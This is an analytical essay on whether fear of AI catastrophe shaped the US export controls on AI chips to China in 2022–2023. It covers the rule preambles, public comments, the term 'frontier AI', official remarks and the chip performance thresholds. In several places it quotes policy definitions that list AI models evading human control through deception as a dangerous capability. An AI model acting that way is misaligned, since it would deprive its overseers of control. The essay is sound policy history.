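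The economic explanation fits the controls on chipmaking equipment better, especially equipment for making memory chips. CSIS concluded that the rule was an attempt to put the most advanced factories of YMTC, a Chinese memory chipmaker, out of business. Apple had recently been considering YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. YMTC made storage chips, which phones and laptops need in large numbers but which matter much less than processors for training AI. Commercial rivalry could explain that part of the rule at least as well as fear of Chinese AI.

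The administration did not treat military and industrial motives as separate. Sullivan said in September 2022 that preserving America's technological edge was both a domestic and a national security issue. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023), he described integrating domestic and foreign policy as the president's "daily direction to us". The two motives don't need to be separated to answer the question about AI risk, because industrial rivalry, if it did contribute, was another reason to restrict China that had nothing to do with an AI catastrophe.

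Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, and their governments were somewhat more open about economic motives. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the aims were to prevent undesirable uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, spoke of preventing military use and said Japan had no particular country in mind. Neither cited a danger from AI itself.

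That agreement would be stronger evidence if the two countries had acted without American pressure. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, recalled that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". A government that gives way to an ally will naturally offer its parliament reasons of its own. The Dutch and Japanese controls also covered chipmaking machines, for which military and commercial motives were always the most likely explanation, so they are weak evidence of why Washington restricted AI chips.

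### Why training chips, and why 2022?

Fear of Chinese missiles and warheads would explain a ban on selling supercomputer parts to China, but it less obviously explains why officials singled out the chips that companies use to train AI. It also doesn't explain why the rule came in 2022, because a Chinese defence university was already building supercomputers with American processors before 2015.

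Chhabra's remarks at Brookings, a week before the rule, are the best evidence that weapons were not the only motive. He said the restrictions covered only the most advanced AI chips and depended on both computing power and "interconnect speed", which is how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Asked about the reasons, he mentioned modelling and what countries could do with "large language models, but obviously, weapons development as well". ChatGPT was released two months later. If he had cared only about simulating warheads, he would have had no reason to bring up language models.

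Part of the answer is that AI training and supercomputing share hardware. The October 2022 control applied to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second. According to CSIS, the second condition was meant to cover chips for data centres and supercomputers but not those in games consoles. Anyone trying to keep China from building supercomputers would have wanted to restrict many of the same chips. The overlap isn't complete, because the physical simulations run on supercomputers usually need more precise arithmetic than AI training does.

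Military planners had their own reasons to care about AI. According to CSET, Chinese leaders expected AI to transform warfare through networks of sensors, machines fighting machines and faster operations, a change they called "intelligentization". An American officer could read those plans and want to deny China the chips without thinking about human extinction. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, had also been urging Washington to treat AI as a military technology. Chhabra's interest in language models could therefore have been entirely military.

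The rule's timing is easier to explain, because several events in 2022 could have prompted it. Early that year, the United States and its allies imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. In his September speech, Sullivan claimed that these had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and said they had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset". In July, the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was making seven-nanometre chips despite the limits of 2020. The CHIPS Act became law in August. Nvidia was also about to release the H100, a much faster successor to the A100, and each month the rule was delayed would have let more of the new chips into China. But if the rule had come in 2021 or 2023, events in those years could also have explained its timing. The events of 2022 therefore show that the timing can be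 explained without AI risk concern, but they don't show what determined it.

The choice of training chips is harder to explain by military motives alone. To respond to the Chinese army's interest in AI by limiting chips' operations per second, officials also had to believe that computing power drives AI progress, a view much less common in 2022 than it is now. For officials who held that view, military reasons would have been enough to want the chip control, but without it they might well have settled for tighter rules on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

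## The reasons given in the rules and in public

In 2022, many people who feared an AI catastrophe believed that computing power drives AI progress. Officials could hold that belief without sharing any of the fear, so the reasons they gave are the obvious place to look for evidence of it. Each rule opens with a preamble in which BIS explained what it was doing and why. The preamble places no duties on exporters, but it is the fullest official account of the government's reasons.

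### From supercomputers to AI models

In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated AI as one of several uses China's government made of fast computers. It wrote that China was using these computers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for work such as radar and jamming, and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China was using AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it objected only to particular uses of AI and never called the technology dangerous in itself. The background section does not mention language models or training AI systems.

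The October 2023 rule added a step to the argument made a year earlier. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that advanced AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted the chips to build such models and overtake the American military. In explaining why it was widening the controls, BIS called "advanced or frontier AI capabilities" particularly problematic and gave "large dual-use AI foundation models" as an example. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on a broad range of data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. BIS also wrote that some chips outside the original controls could train "frontier AI models", which it described as having the most potential for advanced warfare.

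| | October 2022 preamble | October 2023 preamble |
|---|---|---|
| How AI enters the argument | As an application of supercomputers and advanced chips | As large models that developers train on advanced chips |
| Weapons | Nuclear weapons, hypersonic and other advanced missiles | The same, plus unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and cyber attacks |
| Military decisions | Greater speed and accuracy, better planning and logistics | The same |
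| Surveillance | Monitoring and tracking of citizens | High-tech surveillance, with Xinjiang as an example |
| Intelligence assessment quoted | April 2021, on China's plan to at least double its nuclear stockpile | February 2023, on China's rapid progress in AI and data analytics |
| AI escaping human control | Absent | Absent |

BIS quoted the American intelligence agencies on China's warheads in 2022 and on China's AI in 2023. The change shows how much more central AI had become to the argument. Both times the worry was what China's government would do with its new capabilities.

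BIS could have made this move without influence from people worried about catastrophe, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rules, and by October 2023 almost anyone writing about AI chips would have mentioned large models. But ChatGPT's fame doesn't explain the rule's wording. An official who had only read the newspapers would more likely have written "large language models" or "generative AI" than "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern".

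The words "frontier" and "foundation" look like a late addition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them with "As noted earlier in the rule", but the earlier passage has only "advanced AI models". BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023), which put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List the same day as the chip rule, gives much the same reasons about weapons and surveillance without using either word. The BIS press release announcing the whole package doesn't use them either. Probably someone who drafted or reviewed the chip rule was following the AI policy debate closely, and the rest of the agency had not yet picked up the language.

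### The public comments

In the October 2023 rule, BIS sorted the 43 comments on the first rule into 78 topics and answered them. Most were about how to comply. Commenters asked how to count a chip's operations, whether reselling a supercomputer amounts to developing one, and whether an appliance counts as a computer. One worried that American engineers would give up their citizenship to work in China's chip industry.

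The comment under Topic 11 comes closest to concern about AI risk. According to BIS's summary, the commenter thought that monitoring the production of supercomputers and AI would benefit everyone, and that without monitoring they might fall into the wrong hands and "become a threat to the world at large". BIS's full reply was "BIS agrees."

BIS's reply in that exchange is very weak evidence of what anyone at the agency feared. Taken alone, it puts the agency on record as accepting that AI could threaten the world, and the fear of AI in the wrong hands resembles catastrophic misuse, one of the two fears that make up AI risk concern in the strict sense. But the commenter supported the rule because it dealt with the military use of these computers, and BIS filed the comment under a heading for people who agreed with its national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS used the same two opening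 words in its reply to a complaint about an unclear performance formula. An official working through 78 topics also had no reason to dispute a supportive comment.

Topic 12 is more revealing because BIS had an opening to discuss advanced AI and gave a substantive answer. One commenter predicted growing pressure on China to "stay at the frontier of AI" as chips made elsewhere pulled ahead of those available to its developers and military. BIS replied by pointing to military-civil fusion and China's treatment of its own people. It cited the example of an October 2019 decision to put police bodies in Xinjiang on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. Under the next topic, BIS wrote that the best policy both restricts China's access to key technologies and promotes American and allied leadership in them, but it attached no condition about making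 that leadership safe.

None of the 78 topics is a request for safety tests or any other condition on how chip buyers train their models. Timing may partly explain this. The original deadline for comments was 12 December 2022, twelve days after ChatGPT was released, and although BIS extended it, few people outside the field were thinking about such conditions during most of the comment period. Still, apparently nobody used the docket to ask for them, though it was an easy and public way to do so.

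### Where "frontier AI" came from

"Frontier" is an old word for the leading edge of a technology, and the commenter in Topic 12 used it that way. In the summer of 2023 it took on a narrower meaning. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI models" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". They gave four examples of such capabilities:

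- allowing a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyber attacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception.

The definition therefore includes both fears in the strict version of AI risk concern. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed domestic remedies: safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and possibly a licence to release or even to train the most capable models. American companies would have borne most of the burden, since they were building most of these models.

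The paper listed 24 authors, from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, CNAS and several universities. Two were at the law firm Akin Gump, including Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at BIS under President Obama. Listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, but the list shows that by July 2023 some of the people defining frontier AI knew export control law from practice.

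Later the same month, on 26 July, Anthropic (2023), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of such models. The announcement, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic join forces to promote safe AI development* (2023), said that companies creating AI have a responsibility to keep it safe, secure and under human control. The companies defined frontier models by capability alone, as models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones. Futurum Group's analyst note *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* remarked that "frontier models" was not necessarily a widely accepted term yet. BIS used the term in a federal regulation less than three months later.

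BIS seems to have drawn on both meanings of "frontier". In "advanced or frontier", it used the word to describe capability, much as the companies did. Its phrase "capabilities of concern" is close to the "dangerous capabilities" of Anderljung and colleagues. "Dual-use" needs no such explanation, because export control officials had used it for decades.

### The executive order's third danger

Thirteen days after BIS released the second rule, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave "dual-use foundation model" a legal definition. The term covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical,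 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Anderljung and colleagues had written "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" three months earlier. The order's examples about weapons and cyber attacks also match theirs, and only their disinformation example is missing. Coincidence is hard to believe, so the order's drafters must have used either the paper or a source it shares with the order. In process-tracing terms, this is about as close to a smoking gun as the public record offers for the influence of AI risk concern on American policy. However, it is evidence about the executive order, not the chip rule.

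The White House must have been close to finishing the order when BIS released the rule, so the shared phrase probably came from officials who had seen both, which makes the differences informative. BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, which correspond to the order's first two examples, but nothing that matched the third. The rule also treated the Chinese state as the danger, whereas under the order any amateur in any country could build a weapon with AI's help. BIS had taken the term from people who feared AI and applied it to the military uses it had been worried about since 2022.

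President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but a 2026 order created a class of "covered frontier models" for voluntary security oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Officials who reject Biden's approach to AI safety now use its terms, so the use of those terms is weak evidence of what a person fears.

In October 2023, BIS kept defining the controlled chips by their performance, so the new term did not change what the rule covered. The term appeared mainly in the explanations and in a list of questions to the public, including one about cloud customers who train very large models.

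### Why BIS never mentioned losing control

The omission is not strong evidence about the officials' beliefs, because they were not free to give whatever reasons they liked. Some reasons help justify a control under export control law much more than others, as the first rule shows. It restricted goods, and also what American citizens could do to help advanced chip plants in China, even with equipment that had no American content. The Export Control Reform Act provides for controls on that sort of help when it relates to a short list of activities, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had to connect chip plants to weapons in the rule's preamble. It argued that weapons programmes need the most advanced chips and that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which chips are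 for them.

A commenter later pointed out that the rule did not specify whether the listed activities were the only kinds of help it prohibited. In its reply, BIS acknowledged that in certain cases the restricted activities "may not involve WMD-related activities", though it saw a significant possibility that they would. BIS was therefore citing weapons of mass destruction to restrict some work that might have nothing to do with them. Security reasons also helped BIS put its rules into effect before the public had commented. It relied on an exemption in the export control statute and, as a second ground, on another exemption for military and foreign affairs functions.

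An official who feared runaway AI would have had a strong incentive to write about missiles. There is also direct evidence that the 2022 preamble left out something officials were thinking about. A week before the first rule, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council publicly mentioned large language models when asked about the reasons for restricting chips, but they do not appear in BIS's background section.

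The statute is only part of the explanation. BIS included surveillance in both preambles, although it is neither a weapon nor a military operation, and justified this by the foreign policy interest in promoting human rights. It could also have included loss of control without stretching the meaning of "national security". Biden's order treated the evasion of human control as a serious risk to security, and a commentary from the think tank CNAS (2023) described all three of the order's examples as potential national security risks.

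A more likely obstacle is that loss of control is an awkward argument for a rule aimed at China. The danger would be the same in the United States, where BIS was letting companies buy as many chips as they liked, so BIS would have had to show that Chinese developers were more careless than American ones. Even a drafter who feared loss of control would probably have left it out for this reason, which makes its absence weak evidence that the drafters weren't worried about it.

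The text of the rules is enough to answer the narrower question of how much their stated justification owes to AI risk concern. Under the strict definition, neither preamble gives that concern as a reason, though the second uses a few words borrowed from it. The broad definition also includes the fear of authoritarian governments armed with powerful AI, and the passages on surveillance are related to that. But BIS was writing about cameras and data analysis that China's police already had, and it had punished Chinese organisations for such surveillance in 2019. Those passages continue an existing human rights policy and do not depend on AI becoming far more powerful than it was.

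### Raimondo's press call

Officials speaking to reporters don't have to satisfy the export control statute, so their remarks may be more candid. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from a press call about the second rule on 16 October 2023, the day before it came out. She said the changes were "specifically designed to control access to computing power", and that this would significantly slow China's development of "next generation frontier" AI.

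Raimondo's statement goes further than the written reasons. In the same article, Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI in military applications, while Raimondo's quoted words covered China's most advanced AI in general. Someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous in itself might well want to slow it, and Raimondo also spoke of slowing it.

However, she wanted it to arrive more slowly in one country. Her reported remarks did not mention slowing American developers or what AI might do without its makers' consent. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead in a technology that will matter for everything from weapons to medicine would say the same. The remark is much better evidence of a belief that controlling processing power means controlling the pace of AI than of concern about AI risk. By October 2023 a member of the cabinet was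 publicly using that belief to explain the rule, though BIS had not spelled it out in the 2022 preamble.

On the same call, Raimondo stressed that the controls were meant for exports with "clear" national security or human rights implications and should be no more restrictive than necessary. American chip companies were about to lose sales, so she had reason to reassure them. In the next day's press release, she described the government's "clear focus on military applications" and did not mention frontier AI. Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler made the broadest statement in the release. She too was concerned with what people would do with the technology, saying that AI and advanced computing could serve humanitarian good but also undermine global security and advance repression.

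The reactions that Export Compliance Daily collected were about trade and enforcement. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that broad controls imposed without allies could drive foreign customers to other suppliers. Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology policy think tank, agreed that Washington should restrict Chinese innovation and disputed only the method. Michael McCaul, a Republican critic of BIS in the House of Representatives, said the rules "move the ball forward". Paul Scharre of CNAS, which had contributed an author to the frontier AI paper, commented on the administration's determination and flexibility. Nobody in the article mentioned an AI catastrophe. These were the usual participants in the debate over chip controls, and they treated the rules as China policy, although a newsletter for exporters would pick comments that interest exporters.

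### A surprised reaction in October 2022

People worried about AI catastrophe were discussing the first rule in public within a week. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022) appeared on 14 October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its subtitle included a question about the "x-risk effects", where "x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The post summarised the new rules from press coverage and the CSIS report and then listed questions.

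Most of the questions could be answered either way. The controls might set Chinese AI back by years or decades, or they might eventually produce a strong Chinese industry that did not depend on American suppliers. Cutting economic ties could make war more likely because each side would have less to lose. But the controls could make war less likely if the most dangerous moment is when one power overtakes another and they delay it. More tension over chips might also make it harder to work with China on pandemics or the climate. The author did not judge whether the rule made a catastrophe more or less likely, and was surprised by how strong the rule was and how little anyone had discussed these connections.

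The post is evidence against the idea that effective altruists as a movement had campaigned for the rule, since people who have spent years pressing for a policy usually know whether they think it is good. But one pseudonymous contributor's surprise is little evidence of what a few specialists in Washington knew or did, and the contributor assumed that effective altruists whose work the rules affected already knew about them.

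Some replies were admiring, including one from a reader impressed that somebody in government had worked out how to do the most damage to Chinese AI with the least damage to everyone else. Another reader objected to the post's suggestion, taken from CSIS, that the administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential. This reader argued that nearly every large company and government thinks AI is the future in some sense, but that the rule was very unlikely to be even partly motivated by the stronger idea that AI might remake or end human civilisation. So at the time of the first rule, at least one person familiar with AI risk arguments doubted that they had influenced it.

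### The case for the controls from AI risk

The simplest argument in the replies was that the controls would slow China's AI developers by a few years. One reader thought this was good because China more or less did not care about existential risk from AI, while OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading companies, said openly that AI might be an existential risk and had invested in reducing it. If somebody was going to build extremely powerful AI, the reader preferred that it be them. Having fewer serious competitors might also reduce the pressure to cut corners.

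Dario Amodei of Anthropic later became the best-known defender of the controls among people worried about AI risk, and his reasons have been mixed throughout. In an essay of October 2024, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones, he published a defence of the controls that was largely about national power, and most of it did not depend on concern about AI safety. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least for a while, and they might turn that into a lasting advantage.

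Amodei connected the controls to AI risk more directly in his January 2026 essay. He argued that denying chips to autocracies would delay them by a few years, and that democracies could use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully. This differs from the China-competition motive because the lead is a means to safety rather than the goal. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. All of these statements came after both rules, so they show only that someone worried about AI risk can find reasons to support the controls, not that those reasons produced them.

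### The case against them

Opponents with the same worries thought the controls would speed up the race they feared. One reader of the 2022 post, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, expected the rule to convince China's government that AI was central to military power and that the United States saw itself in an arms race. The reader thought Beijing would then put even more money and talent into AI. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a stronger version of this argument, that great-power competition over such a technology is reckless in itself.

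Another objection was that the controls would give up American leverage. As long as Chinese companies depended on American chips, Washington could in principle have offered access in exchange for safety standards. Once it had cut them off and they had learned to make their own, it would have nothing to offer. The reader who raised this also thought the controls made war with China more likely, and that even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war was too much. But the same reader thought slowing Chinese AI was good, and could not say how the two effects balanced.

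Much of the disagreement was about whether Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones. One reader challenged the claim that China did not care about existential risk, asked for evidence and questioned whether Washington was any better placed to regulate its companies. The reader who had made the claim conceded that the answer was unclear. A third reader pointed out that in May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles that called for research into the risks of superintelligence and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Organisations in either country can publish principles without following them, so this did not settle the matter.

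The other main uncertainty was what the United States would do with a lead. Amodei's 2026 argument depends on democracies using part of it to be more careful. If American companies use the time to race one another, the controls delay China without making anyone more careful. Another reader in 2022 thought the rule was very bad news because it suggested that the American government had begun to take transformative AI seriously and wanted to have it.

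People who feared an AI catastrophe reached opposite conclusions about the controls, so an official who consulted them in 2022 would have heard conflicting advice. Even CSET, which had funding from donors worried about AI risk, had advised against an embargo. One supporter, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the controls a step in the right direction but noted that American policymakers wanted to curb China's technological growth and had no intention of pausing AI. The writer expected this difference to divide policymakers from people working on AI safety over time.

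## What the rules covered and why the coverage changed

Officials had to turn whatever advice they took into thresholds that a company could check against its products. These thresholds are better evidence of what officials wanted than their stated reasons, because a small change in a threshold could decide whether Nvidia could sell a chip in China.

### The 2022 chip test

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for a chip only if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than its working memory.

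The processing score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Most AI chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a score of 4,800. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed, but could ignore speeds that relied on "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros in its data.

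Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second without this shortcut:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 therefore exceeded the threshold by only 4 per cent. Its NVLink connection, which joins it to other chips in the same server, carries 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold for connection speed. Officials probably set both thresholds just low enough to include the A100, which they had already restricted by letter in August. If they had instead worked out how much computing power was dangerous, the thresholds would be unlikely to match the chip so closely.

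Still, the test caught these chips because of the kind of arithmetic that AI developers use. Physical simulations, including those of warheads, usually need 64-bit numbers. At that length, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,248, and the much faster H100 scores about 4,300, still below the threshold of 4,800. AMD's MI250, a chip for scientific supercomputers, would have exceeded the threshold on its 64-bit speed alone. So the test covered chips for either purpose, but an official concerned only with warheads could have written a threshold for 64-bit arithmetic.

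### Supercomputers, chip factories and American staff

BIS did set such a threshold for supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit limit. Anyone who knew that certain chips or computer parts would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the parts were much too slow to meet the chip test. One commenter complained that this could stop the shipment of a standard laptop if somebody was using it in a supercomputer.

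In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether ordinary commercial data centres were starting to meet this definition. It wanted to keep covering machines that support foreign government agencies while sparing those "strictly involved in the commercial sector". This is what we would expect if the motive were military. The chip control had no such exemption for commercial buyers.

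For chip factories, BIS used different thresholds again. A supplier needed a licence to send anything subject to American export law to a plant in China for making chips, if it knew that the plant produced any of the following:

- processors and other logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one, or with three-dimensional transistors
- storage chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells
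- working-memory chips of the 18-nanometre generation or a more advanced one.

BIS also controlled certain machines that deposit thin layers of material on chips, and items for Chinese companies building their own chipmaking equipment. Limits on "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, covered equipment that American export law did not otherwise reach. For example, an American engineer at a Dutch company now needed a licence to service a Dutch machine at one of these plants. An engineer who didn't know how advanced a plant was still needed a licence to service chipmaking equipment there.

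The companion equipment rule of 2023 added several dozen items, according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*. Most were for making logic chips below 16 nanometres, and the aim was to match controls that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted. The rule also made exceptions for some Americans working for companies in allied countries.

Someone worried about AI risk might support the equipment controls as a whole, but would have had little reason to include storage chips.

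### The A800 and the new test

In November 2022, a month after the first rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was an A100 with the NVLink speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Its processing score was still 4,992, but it met only one of the rule's two conditions for requiring a licence, so Nvidia could sell it without one. The company did the same with the H100 in March 2023 and called the result the H800.

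A single A800 calculates at the same speed as an A100. Its slower link to other chips matters only when chips work together, and developers can reduce the delay by arranging their training so that chips exchange less data. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had learned of chips not covered by the original control that had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

BIS therefore removed the link-speed condition, although it told one commenter that it had kept it. It renamed the processing score "total processing performance" and added "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. CSIS describes the change as largely aimed at the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2. A data-centre chip now fell into the upper tier, for which exports to China needed a licence, if it had either

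- a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A lower tier covered data-centre chips with either

- a total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For the lower tier, an exporter to China could notify BIS and go ahead if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Exporters could not use this route for military buyers. The control did not cover chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. Exporters could use the notification route for such chips that scored higher. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year but only 200 new licence applications.

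The density condition was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, well below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would stay at about 6 and it would still be in the upper tier. If Nvidia split the design into four, each chip would score 1,248 and fall outside both tiers, but buyers would need four times as many chips and many more connections between them.

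The table uses Nvidia's published chip areas and speeds for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Processing score | Link speed (GB a second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
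| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Free | Notification |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule, and its score shows how closely the company worked to the thresholds. At 2,368, it is far below 4,800 and just 32 points below 2,400. It does exceed 1,600, so its density matters:

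2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's performance density is below both 5.92 and 3.2, so the chip falls outside both tiers. Nvidia kept the density low by using a piece of silicon as large as the H100's and running it at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. A chip with the H20's score needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so the rule made any such chip expensive to manufacture.

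Because BIS had dropped the link-speed condition, Nvidia could give the H20 a faster link than the A100's. It also gave the chip very fast memory, which neither rule limited. Training depends heavily on calculating speed, but memory speed is often the limit when running a finished model. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its processing score suggests, and it became the subject of later disputes over the controls.

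### More countries

The 2022 chip control applied to exports to China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to three existing groups of countries, which it had drawn up over national security, missile technology and US arms embargoes. It exempted countries that were also on its lists of close partners. CSIS counted 43 additional countries, including some with a high risk of resale, such as Kyrgyzstan, whose chip trade had risen unusually fast.

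Outside China and the other embargoed countries, officials would presume that a licence should be approved unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in an embargoed country. Chinese-owned companies also needed a licence for chips delivered anywhere in the world, even to Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centres abroad and continue to train AI models there. It also wanted to block resale through third countries, particularly those with commercial or research ties to Chinese AI.

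A British or Japanese company could still buy as many chips as it liked, regardless of what it planned to train or how carefully. BIS asked only whether the chips might reach China or another embargoed country. It did not ask whether the buyer had safety rules, which someone who feared loss of control or catastrophic misuse would have wanted to know.

### Rented chips

Instead of buying a thousand A100s, a company in Shanghai could rent them in a data centre in Virginia, upload its data, train a model and download the result. The chips would never leave the United States, and under BIS guidance dating from 2009, renting out computing power is not in itself an export. A commenter on the first rule warned that Chinese users could get round the supercomputer controls in this way. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

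This gap weakened the control on large AI models more than the control on weapons design. A nuclear weapons laboratory has good reason not to run its simulations on an American company's computers, while a commercial AI developer has less to hide. Someone who mainly feared a dangerous model would therefore have wanted to close the gap early. But the gap may be weak evidence of officials' priorities, because export law is a poor fit for a service that sends no chip abroad.

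In 2023 BIS asked cloud providers what further rules might be needed for customers developing "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". It suggested identifying these models by their number of parameters, the compute used to train them or the amount of training data. It also asked how a provider would recognise such a customer and whether compliance was feasible.

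BIS's question to the public covered any customer training a very large model and did not mention China. That scope would be expected if the motive were concern about AI risk, but not if it were competition with China. However, BIS referred to the question in its reply about Chinese users, so it probably had mainly them in mind. The question also imposed no obligations on anyone.

### A chip that could not join a large cluster

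BIS also asked for proposals for chips restricted so that they would work in small groups but not in the large clusters that developers use to train the biggest models. It offered to consider exempting such chips from the controls.

BIS gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI chips with fast connections to one another, but able to send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second to or from the outside. The chips could identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. One gigabyte a second is a six-hundredth of the A100's link speed, so a buyer could not usefully combine many of these products into one machine for training.

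A group of 256 A100s could in theory train a model the size of GPT-3 in about six weeks. A model that needed a hundred times as much compute would take about twelve years. The design would therefore have allowed much ordinary AI work while making the largest models impractical. It would also have prevented anyone from building a supercomputer, since 256 A100s have only about 5 per cent of the 64-bit capacity that BIS's definition requires.

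The exempt products would have suited some of the military uses that BIS said it feared in the same rule. A developer could train useful systems for automatic target recognition or self-piloting weapons on far fewer than 256 chips. The exemption would therefore make little sense to an official who worried mainly about better drones, but good sense to one who worried mainly about the largest models, whether in China's hands or anyone's. BIS's question about the exemption comes closer than anything else in the two rules to the thinking of people who study compute because of AI risk, but BIS did not adopt the idea as a requirement.

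### Scoring the rules

Each motive predicts different contents for the rules, and the table compares those predictions with what BIS actually did.

| Feature | What the two rules did | Motive it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits at home | None | No evidence, since export rules do not cover domestic training |
| Countries | China in 2022; in 2023 also likely routes to China, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Military and China-competition |
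| Cloud access | No limits; in 2023 a question about customers who train very large models | The question fits AI risk concern |
| Model weights | No new limits | None of the three |
| Conditions | No safety tests; notified exports closed to military buyers | Military |
| Chipmaking equipment | Strict controls on China, tightened in 2023 | Military and China-competition, possibly the others |
| Allies | Largely exempt, with or without AI safety rules | Military and China-competition, or fear of an authoritarian lead |

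The binding parts of both rules fit the military and China-competition motives well. Neither rule contains a clause that burdened an American company for the sake of safety without also hindering China. Only the two questions BIS asked the public in 2023 fit AI risk concern better than they fit those motives, and the October 2022 rule has nothing comparable.

When BIS tightened its restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations in 2022, it also chose those with ties to weapons and surveillance. They included seven national supercomputing centres, several universities with military ties, and companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, best known for facial recognition. They did not include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had announced one of the world's largest models in 2021, although the general chip control still applied to it.

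### AI training and AI risk

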